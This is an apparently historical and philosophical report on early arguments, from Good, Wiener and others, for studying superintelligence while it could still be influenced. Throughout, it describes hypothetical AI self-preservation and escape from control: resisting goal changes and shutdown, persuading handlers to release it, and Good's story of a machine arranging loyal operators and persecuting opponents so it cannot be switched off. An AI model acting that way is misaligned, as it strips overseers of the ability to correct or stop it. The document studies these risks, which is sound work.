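# Early calls for philosophers and theologians to study superintelligence while it could still be influenced

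## The claim and its parts

From about 1959, a small number of mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and science-fiction writers argued that people should think through the arrival of machines cleverer than humans before anyone could build one. They reasoned that once such machines existed, people might no longer be able to influence what the machines did or what became of humanity. Some of them turned to moral philosophers and theologians as well as engineers, because part of the problem was deciding what a very powerful machine ought to value. The argument later passed into AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm.

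### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, from scientific creativity to social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers, or brain tissue grown in a dish. The definition excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. Each can do things that no individual can, but its parts are not integrated closely enough to form one intellect, and nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), illustrated the gap with a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

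An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine ability that might follow once machines can design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person's intellectual activities. The explosion would follow because designing machines is one of those activities. In Chalmers's account, a machine more intelligent than its human designers will also be a better designer, so it can produce a machine more intelligent than any they could have produced, including itself. Its successor can then do the same.

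Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster without necessarily getting more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process before speed became infinite, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

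Early writers did not have the term "alignment" and wrote instead about a machine's aims or motivation. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The definition does not specify whose values those should be, so a machine that faithfully served a tyrant would meet it.

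### The argument, premise by premise

The early texts mostly give the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. The step from human-level to superhuman machines may be quick.
3. The machine's goals, or the conditions of its creation, decide much of what follows.
4. These are hard to change afterwards.
5. Choosing them well raises philosophical problems that nobody has solved.
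6. Such problems take years of work.
7. So the work must start before the machine exists.

If superintelligence is impossible, there is nothing to prepare for. Several philosophers have argued for limits on what machines can be or do. J. R. Lucas held that Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, shows that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus held that no computer could reproduce human thinking, and John Searle that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, and he points out that most of them don't bear on whether superintelligence could arise and change the world. Lucas and Dreyfus argued against particular kinds of computing machine, and a superintelligence need not be one of those. Searle's objection is about whether a machine has a mind, but a system with superintelligent outputs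 would transform the world even if it understood nothing.

The argument also doesn't require certainty that superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom saw no good reason to dismiss as negligible the chance that it would arrive within the lifetime of some people alive in 2003, and he thought even a small chance deserved serious study given the stakes.

The case for starting early also depends partly on how fast AI improves. Bostrom allowed that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If it took a century, people could study machines slightly more able than themselves, learn from the machines' faults and work out the philosophy as they went. They would still need to prepare, but would have much less reason to begin decades early.

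Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most detailed argument against this premise. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. He also cites evidence that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its regular doubling of hardware capacity only by spending vastly more on research. An intelligence explosion would require machine intelligence to escape this pattern for a long time, and he thinks nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect that.

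This is a serious objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion would take days or months. It weakens the case for early work less, because that case requires only that machines improve faster than philosophers make progress. Even a slow explosion lasting twenty years could leave little time to settle what a superintelligence should value.

The claim that a machine's goals decide much of what follows rests on two ideas in Bostrom's paper. A first superintelligence might be powerful enough to bring about almost any outcome and defeat attempts to stop it, and its motives need not resemble human ones. Its only aim could be to serve humanity, but it could equally be to make paperclips, in which case it might turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. (Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that any level of intelligence can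 go with any goal.) The phrase "conditions of its creation" covers the human side, above all who builds the machine and for whose benefit. Bostrom worried that its builders might have it serve only themselves. His 1998 "track hypothesis" is an especially strong version of the premise. It holds that the values present at the machine's creation put the future on a course it will follow to its end.

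The claim would fail if either of two views were true. The first is that greater intelligence brings better values with it, so nobody needs to choose them. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that more general intelligence might mean better moral reasoning, but adds that the machine would also need suitable moral motivation. Someone would have to supply that motivation, which brings back the original problem. The second view is that markets, rivalry or evolution fix the outcome whatever the designers intend, in which case the work would be useless however early it started.

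Bostrom argues that a machine's goals would be hard to change because it judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and becoming a machine with goal Y would make X less likely, it will not make the change. The same reasoning gives it grounds to resist people who try to change its goals. An off-switch does not obviously help either. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others on how much value a machine should place on being shut down. If it values shutdown too little, it resists, and if it values shutdown too much, it has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. If the designers make it indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

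Bostrom restricted his argument to machines with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal. He noted that humans may not have a top goal, and Burden and colleagues think it unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would have to maximise anything. So the premise depends partly on design. Bostrom recommended the design that makes it true, arguing that a machine with a friendly top goal would then stay friendly. But a mistaken goal would last just as long. If the premise were false, designers could proceed by trial and error, as they do with most technology, and repair a bad first choice.

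The next premise, that people disagree about what the machine should value, is the reason to involve philosophers. If everyone agreed, the remaining problem would be technical and engineers could handle it alone. In his paper, Bostrom recommends "friendliness" as the top goal but leaves open how to understand it and how to divide it between different people and nonhuman creatures. He also describes a subtler failure than the paperclips, a world that looks desirable to us now but turns out to have permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

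Letting a superintelligence do the philosophy would considerably reduce the work people must do beforehand, but would not eliminate it. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and better minds. But a machine will only answer such a question honestly and act on the answer if its goals already lead it to, and people have to choose those goals beforehand.

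The last part of the claim is that these problems would take years to solve. If a few months of concentrated effort were enough, governments or companies could wait until engineers were close to building a superintelligence and commission the work then. The long history of moral philosophy suggests that the problems would take longer, but nobody has a real estimate. In an interview with the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom said that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence is "something we will not know until we have solved it". The case for starting early also depends on an unstated assumption that work done without any machine to examine will apply to the machine that is eventually built. Otherwise, an early start could gain nothing, even on problems that take decades.

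A reader can find each of the argument's six premises plausible without finding its conclusion likely. If the reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is only about one in four. Supporters can accept that figure because they think the stakes justify the work even at much lower odds.

### What would end the chance to act

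In this report, "window for influence" means the period in which human choices can still set a superintelligence's goals or the conditions of its creation. The term is a later one that most of the early authors did not use, so each author's own wording will appear alongside it. They also disagreed about what would end this period, and three answers recur.

The most familiar way people could lose influence over a superintelligence is that it takes control. It could out-plan the people in charge of it, and Bostrom thought that even one confined to an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. On this view, people keep their influence as long as they can actually switch the machine off, even if it is already much smarter than they are.

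The second is that the machine's goals become fixed. This could happen much earlier, perhaps when the machine first runs. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports Bostrom's view that people must work out how to control an AI before turning it on, because afterwards it will resist changes to its final goals. But people can still erase a weak machine that resists, whatever its goals are. Fixed goals end the chance to act only once the machine can also protect them, or hide them until it can.

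Competition between countries could leave people no choice but to give machines control, even while they were still able to switch them off. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments, reprints a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade argued that a government that limited what its machine could know would get poor advice from it, while one that set no limits would in effect hand the country over to it. Yet a nation led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the rest, so the others would have to surrender control to machines of their own or submit to a country that had already done so. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued similarly in 1988 that people had very little choice about building intelligent machines if their culture was to remain viable.

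How the chance to influence superintelligence might end affects both the deadline and the kind of work that would help. Research on confinement and shutdown would address the risk of a takeover. If the system's goals become fixed once it runs, the moral philosophy has to be finished before the first run. Neither kind of work does much about a race between states, which calls for treaties and could end that chance years before any superintelligence existed.

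### Turing's remark of 1951

Predicting the end of human control did not by itself lead anyone to ask for preparatory work. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme whose regular panel included the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

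Turing covered the possibility of superhuman machines, a quick transition and a takeover, but he didn't suggest that people might choose the machines' goals. Without that idea, he had no task to assign to anyone. He did expect intellectuals to have plenty to do once the machines existed, trying to understand what the machines were saying. In another BBC talk that year he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", and added that people would feel greatly humbled even so. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years, a range too wide to make the problem urgent. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

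In the following decades, most philosophers who wrote about AI took up the question that opens Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), "Can machines think?" That question seemed to come first, because thinking machines would have no consequences if they could not exist. Logic and the philosophy of mind also already had tools for it, whereas talk of consequences sounded like science fiction. Chalmers suggested in 2010 that the "highly speculative flavor" of that subject had put academics off.

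## I. J. Good and the request for a discussion before 1980

The statistician I. J. Good added an idea missing from Turing's talk, that people might choose the aims of such machines. After taking a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, Good joined the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he was for a time the main statistician in Turing's team (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). He later became famous as a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. This way of thinking shows in his papers on machines, where he often gave a date or rough odds for what he expected and did not treat a small probability as a reason to ignore a question.

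### An aim for the machines, 1959 to 1962

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture for IBM dated 2 June 1959, discussed perceptrons, simple learning machines that imitate networks of nerve cells. Good wrote that once a machine was capable enough, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

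Some of Good's ideas were already in circulation. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes 1949 lectures in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that, above a critical level of complexity, automata could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive. Good added the aim of service, but he did not say what would count as service or who would decide. Fiction had already shown how such an aim could go wrong. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

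Good gave a fuller picture in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-formed scientific ideas that he edited. He observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but spent only about a million of them on creatures in human form. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before.

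Such machines, if "properly 'motivated'", could offer useful political and economic advice. Good thought they would need to, because they would create problems of their own. Curing disease would cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment. He expected some readers to object that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile example is the more useful part of his reply, because if a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything, its designers have to think about its aims whatever they believe about its mind.

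Good thought a selfish machine might not want to design a better one, because the better one would replace it. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead. That would restart the intelligence explosion, but it would also give more power to a machine that was still selfish.

Good briefly proposed that there should sooner or later be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. This looks very optimistic beside Cade's 1966 argument that rivalry would force nations to hand control to their machines. Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that it would all happen in 1978.

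### The argument of 1965

The paper Good is now remembered for, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of two talks. He gave one in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to the acknowledgements reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. In it, Good was mainly interested in how to build such a machine. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells represent meaning. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's fifty or so pages. The other sections cover topics such as communication, recall and the economy of meaning.

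In one famous paragraph, Good argued from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition requires a machine that is better than everyone at everything, so it includes the ability to design machines. It does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements could shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that one manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none is more than about a fifth better than the first. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find bears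 on how quickly the improvements would shrink.

The definition also leaves open whether anyone will ever build such a machine. Good addressed this in a separate argument against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reprints a passage in which Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

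The doubled cost is a guess, as was the small percentage difference between the baby and the baby Newton in 1962. Both guesses depend on intelligence growing as engineers add components. In a note to the 1962 chapter, Good considered the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, as a business or a country can. This would explain why genius sometimes goes with madness. He preferred other explanations. He wrote that geniuses and madmen often suffer ill-treatment when young, and that the human head may already be as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy.

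People who quote the paragraph often drop its last clause. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online collection at organism.earth, ends the sentence at "need ever make". The omission changes the meaning considerably, because in the full sentence Good says that people could stop inventing things if a condition held, and he does not assure readers that it would.

Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them. This is an odd condition, because a machine that gives truthful advice about how to restrain it is already under considerable control. People would have to achieve that much control unaided before the machine could help them with the rest. The condition is not circular, since modest obedience might be much easier to build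 than complete safety, but somebody still has to know how to build it, and Good's proviso does not explain how. The advice would also have to remain good for a long time. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later wrote about the same prospect, rejected the hope of docility altogether.

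### How the hope and the warning fit together

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good does not defend the claim there, but turns directly to the human brain. Barrat suggests that Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which only better thinking could solve, and that his experience at Bletchley Park had taught him that machines could help save a country. This is conjecture, but the timing fits. Good gave the Los Angeles talk in the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and he later described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War".

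Good's hope and his warning are consistent. His opening sentence makes the machine necessary for survival but not sufficient, and his proviso adds another requirement. A person could hold both views by comparing two risks. If humanity had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself without the machine and a 20 per cent chance of being killed by the machine if it were built, building it would be the safer choice but still terrifying. Good gave no such figures, but his position has the same structure.

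The two views conflict over the word "early". If people are in danger until the machine arrives, each year of delay prolongs that danger, but it also allows more preparation, which is valuable if docility is hard to achieve. Good does not explain in the opening sentence or the proviso how to weigh the danger against the need for preparation. Discussion partly resolves the conflict, because people can discuss safeguards while engineers keep building. That may be why Good could ask for discussion while still wanting the machine built early.

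By the end of his life, Good no longer thought the bet was a good one. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, and Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's assistant. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought that people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and that people were lemmings. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their makers' rivalry. By 1998 he expected such rivalry to put the machines in charge, and work on making them docile would not end the rivalry.

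### The request of 1970 and its missing term

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, predicts an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed". He called this his main reason for raising the subject, and said that someone should start an association to consider it. The article also sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and covers many possible applications, including a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries.

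Good's request is the earliest known of its kind to set a deadline, and the deadline fits his forecasts at the time. By 1965 he said only that a superintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, so a discussion that finished in 1980 would leave perhaps two decades to use the results. If he had kept to his earlier guess of 1978, the discussion would have finished two years too late.

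His reason was that, even if the chance of the machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about it. Written as a rule for deciding whether the work is worth paying for, this becomes:

p × S × d > C

Here p is the probability that the machine arrives in the period in question, and S, the stakes, is how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one. The difference the work makes, d, is how much it raises the chance of a good outcome if the machine arrives. C is the cost, including whatever else the same people could have done with their time. The left-hand side is ordinary expected value. If the chance of a good outcome once the machine exists is q without the work and q + d with it, the gain from the work is p × (q + d) × S − p × q × S = p × d × S.

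Good gave p and S in words, saying that the chance was small and the repercussions enormous. He did not give d, perhaps because he thought it hardly mattered when discussion costs so little. If the chance of the machine were 1 per cent, the stakes could be put at 10 trillion dollars, which was roughly three years of the world's output in 1970 and surely undervalues human survival. On those figures, an association that spent a million dollars a year for ten years would be worth the money if it raised the chance of a good outcome by one part in ten thousand.

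That is a low bar, but the association could have failed to meet it. If the people who eventually built the machine never read the association's work, or if the work applied only to kinds of machine that nobody went on to build, d would be zero. It could even be negative if the discussion persuaded a government that the machine was worth racing to build. Large stakes multiply a small harm as much as a small benefit, so the size of the repercussions cannot settle the matter by itself. Good's argument shows that the subject deserved some attention, but to show that an association would have helped, he would have needed to explain what it could find out and who would act on its findings.

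Good's own paper also shows that the stakes are harder to estimate than "enormous" suggests. He imagined a future in which machines had taken over and people had died out. If the machines were not conscious, this "zombie world" would be busy and complicated but pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it, and he gave it a utility of zero. He thought many human societies had done worse, because most of their people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. So in his view extinction was not the worst outcome, and the value of preventing it depended on how people would otherwise have lived. In 1962 he had also allowed that machines might feel pleasure and pain, in which case a world of machines might be worth much more than zero, or much less. Estimating S therefore requires taking positions in moral philosophy and the philosophy of mind.

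### Why switching off the power might not be enough

Good did give one example of what a discussion of safeguards could turn up. Some people had suggested standing ready to switch off the machine's power supply, much as Turing had in 1951. Good replied with a story in which the machine could recommend its own operators, advising good pay and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Next it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

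In the early steps the machine gives sensible-sounding advice, as its owners built it to do, without using force or breaking any rule. In 1962, Good had looked forward to machines making such suggestions about politics and economics. By the time anyone has a reason to switch the machine off, the person standing next to the switch owes his job to the machine. People in this story lose control through a series of their own decisions, so gradually that it would be hard to say afterwards when it happened.

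The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on, but Good does not explain why it should. Bostrom's later argument about goals supplies a reason, since a machine can pursue almost any goal better while it is running. The owners could also refuse to take the machine's advice about their own staff. That might work for a while, but a machine clever enough to plan all this could probably find another channel, and, as Cade pointed out, the more its owners restrict the machine, the less useful it is to them. The comparison with politicians is weaker than it looks, since voters can remove a politician partly because his rivals are about as clever as he is and want his job.

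Good's early argument has held up well. Without an ultraintelligent machine to study, he saw that an obvious safeguard was unreliable and could say where people should look instead. This is some evidence that d need not be zero, although finding a flaw in a plan improves the outcome only if the people with the plan hear about it.

### Asking the machine to do the philosophy

Good returned to motivation in a 1982 paper, asking what it would take to design an ethical machine. The obvious answer was to solve ethics first, but he wrote, in a passage *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, "Unfortunately, after 2500 years, the philosophical problems are nowhere near solution." He then raised the alternative of building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems, which he said "cannot be ruled out". This is the first known statement of what can be called delegation.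 Chalmers's 2010 paper and Bostrom's 2014 book contain later forms of it.

This idea was consistent with much of Good's earlier writing. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem. In 1962 he described machines solving the troubles they caused, and saw no need to work out how they would communicate because they would suggest a method themselves. In 1965 he proposed that the machine explain how to control it, and by 1982 that it also explain what it ought to value. He was not very confident in any of these proposals, and "cannot be ruled out" is a weak endorsement.

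Good's 1965 proviso that the machine be docile applies here too. As with Bostrom's suggestion of putting such questions to a superintelligence, the makers must already have given the machine a motive to answer honestly. They must also have built it to leave the world alone while it thinks and, if they want it to act on its answer, to accept new aims afterwards. Delegation therefore replaces the question of what a superintelligence should value with the smaller question of how to make one answer honestly and wait. This is worth doing if the smaller question really is easier, but it fails if nobody can say what honesty and waiting mean for such a machine without first doing much of the philosophy.

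A machine's answer to an ethical question would also be hard to check. In his 1962 chapter, Good described a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If O is the top of the triangle and A and B are the corners of its base, then triangle AOB is congruent to triangle BOA, because OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same. Few people would think of comparing a triangle with its own reflection, but anyone who knows a little geometry can see at once that the proof works. Ethics has no comparable way to check an answer. If 2,500 years of argument have not produced agreement, people will not easily recognise the right answer from a machine. They would have to take it largely on trust, and so rely once more on the machine's motives. A machine that could arrange to have friendly operators could also recommend a moral theory that suited it.

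In a note at the end of the 1962 chapter, the editor raises another doubt: some problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them, and people may have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but ethics is a better example if understanding what matters to people depends partly on having lived as a person. In that case, people would have to do the philosophy themselves even if they had a perfectly docile machine.

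### What came of the request

There is no known record of an association of the kind Good wanted forming by 1980, though his ideas did find some readers. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote, in words very close to Good's, that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. But he doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of such a device. If he was right, there was little basis for a discussion of safeguards.

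The 1970 paper seems to have received almost no attention at first. The earliest articles to cite it for its treatment of superintelligence appear to date from 2012. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed it with Good's papers of 1959, 1965 and 1982. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cited it and two of the others as sources for the idea of an intelligence explosion, for which the 1965 paper would have been enough. Of these three 2012 works, Muehlhauser's timeline was the one that singled out the proposal for an association.

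Something like the association eventually appeared. Almost fifty years after the 1965 paper, a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a centre at Cambridge to study technologies that might cause human extinction, including AI. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which presents the plan, begins with Good, though it places his 1965 paper in the magazine *New Scientist*. It presents him as an optimist who thought human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and as predicting the last invention that mankind "will ever make", although he wrote "need" rather than "will". It omits both his proviso and his 1970 request.

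Good's request may have been neglected because he published it in a new environmental journal, where few philosophers or computer scientists would have looked for it, and surrounded it with predictions about other things. In the passage itself, he didn't name any members, call on a particular profession, or suggest a first question to discuss. In 1982 he recognised that part of the problem was philosophical, but he thought of consulting the machine about it rather than human philosophers.

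## Wiener, LaChat and de Garis: calls to theologians and moral philosophers

In 1964, eighteen years before Good thought of asking a machine to do moral philosophy, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* dismissed the hope that machines would take over people's difficult thinking. Wiener compared it to a Roman master's hope that a slave who was also a Greek philosopher would think for him. He wrote that a goal-seeking machine will seek our goals only if we design it to, and that its designers must foresee what that involves, so people would still have to do the difficult thinking, and do it earlier.

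Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He used religious ideas to explain what could go wrong with machines, but he did not ask theologians to work on the problem. No early author seems to have specifically asked theologians to study superintelligence. Michael LaChat came closest in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), where he complained that theological ethicists had been silent about AI. Hugo de Garis, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), explicitly asked moral philosophers rather than theologians.

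### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting what he saw as a common belief, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and that people will therefore always be able to step in. The article appeared in *Science* and came from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, the same year as Good's lecture for IBM.

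His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts (checkers) at IBM. The program scored each legal move as a weighted sum of features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed past games to look for weights that fitted the won games better than the lost ones.

Wiener's book gives 9, 4 and 4 as example weights for command, mobility and pieces, and 10, 3 and 2 as an alternative. Suppose move A scores 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while move B scores 2, 3 and 1. With the first weights, B beats A by 34 to 31. With the second, A beats B by 33 to 31. Samuel chose the features, but the program changed their weights with experience, and so changed its move. After ten to twenty hours of training it could beat Samuel, although he was no expert and later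 learned to beat it again.

Wiener thought people could probably work out what any machine was doing sooner or later, but perhaps only after it had finished. He compared this to a driver who notices a wall too late and hits it even though his brakes work. He also compared it to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no sense of his position from them. Someone in charge of a fast machine could likewise have a working off-switch and not know when to use it. Unlike the operators in Good's 1970 story, Wiener's would be willing to switch the machine off, but they would act too late.

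The most extreme case Wiener considered was nuclear war. A machine that decided when to launch would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If victory in the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

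On this account, people lose their influence when they start a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably to be stopped. This can happen many times, and with machines much stupider than their owners. Wiener therefore gives a strong reason to settle a machine's purpose before each start, but a weaker reason to begin decades earlier, since the work could wait until somebody was designing the machine. He did ask for a longer view at the end of the article. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, and that people must use their full imagination to see where new powers may lead. But he was talking mainly about scientists, and he set them no particular question or date.

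Wiener's view of slavery bears on Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Wiener called slavery self-contradictory as well as cruel, because owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The comparison with machines is limited, since a clever slave disobeys because he has his own aims, and a machine might have no aims beyond those its makers gave it. But such a machine would still be dangerous if its makers chose those aims badly, because it would carry them out faithfully.

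### Religious ideas in *God and Golem, Inc.*

The book grew out of talks Wiener gave at Yale and at Royaumont Abbey near Paris. According to Brain Pickings, it won a National Book Award after his death. Wiener set aside whether religion is true and compared situations in religious books with situations in cybernetics. He admitted that he was doing violence to religion by forcing it into his own frame.

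Wiener used the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* to show that a creator can lose to his creation. In both, the Devil, who on the orthodox view was created by God, plays a game with God for human souls. Wiener argued that nobody could seriously compete with an omnipotent God, so if the conflict is real, God is less than omnipotent and may lose. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a more limited creator, and Samuel did lose to the machine he built. Many believers would reject this theology, but the point about machines does not depend on it.

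The belief that God made humans in his own image led Wiener to ask whether a machine could make another machine in its image. By an "operative image" he meant one that does what the original does, whether or not it looks the same. He then sketched a way to copy a machine whose workings are unknown:

1. Feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and into a set of standard components.
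2. Multiply the unknown machine's output by the output of each component, and average each product over time.
3. Use each average as the setting for that component. Combined at these settings, the components will imitate the unknown machine.

The copying is never exact, so the copies vary, and a copy can itself be copied, which passes its variations on. Wiener thought this made a kind of evolution by natural selection possible. De Garis later centred his argument on machines that change in ways nobody chose.

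Wiener compared the misuse of automation to sorcery and to simony, the sale of the Church's offices and powers. He described the Black Mass as a kind of theft, in which the sorcerer agrees with the Church that the consecrated Host can perform miracles but uses it for his own advantage. Wiener thought people committed an equivalent sin when they used automation merely for profit or to start a nuclear war. He was especially critical of "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because machines never answer back and partly because they can be blamed. He expected the official who started the next nuclear war to ease his conscience by blaming a machine.

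The Golem of the title is the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague supposedly brought to life, and Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. But he relied more on folk tales and horror stories than on scripture to explain why machines are dangerous. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal.

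Wiener came closest to calling for early study when he discussed fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. He wrote that they are of little use against dangers nobody has recognised, and that only "a very careful study of society" would reveal a remote danger to the whole human race before it arrived. Elsewhere he said that honest clergymen, like scientists and men of letters, should seriously try out heretical opinions even if they later reject them. He was defending the comparison of machines with living things and did not ask the clergy to study superhuman machines.

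Wiener also wrote that no single age is wise enough to decide permanently how society should run, and that rigidity was more dangerous than any particular rigid doctrine. This is a reason to be wary of fixing a machine's values permanently. If a superintelligence's goals become fixed when it first runs, as Bostrom later argued, its makers' moral philosophy at the time could become permanent. Wiener preferred systems in which a person keeps judging the machine's work. A translator, for example, could choose among sentences that a machine suggested, because nobody can yet reduce good translation to rules. This lets people revise the machine's purpose, but only if the machine is slow enough for them to judge its work.

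Wiener drew vivid comparisons and a vocabulary for blame from religion, but he had already made his main arguments, about speed and literal-mindedness, in the 1960 article, which used almost no theology. The book did not always connect the two subjects clearly, and The Harvard Crimson's reviewer compared reading it to watching a mountain goat bound from peak to peak.

### LaChat and the machine as an experimental subject

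LaChat taught at the Methodist Theological School in Ohio and published his article in *AI Magazine*, which AI researchers read. He had earlier taught a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician. Most of the students began by flatly rejecting the possibility of AI, and in discussion they turned out to be assuming a soul or mind that did not depend on the brain. LaChat found no evidence for that assumption. He thought it possible in principle to build a "personal" AI, one with the self-awareness and language of a person. He proposed to recognise it with Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner who exchanges messages with it and a human cannot tell which is which.

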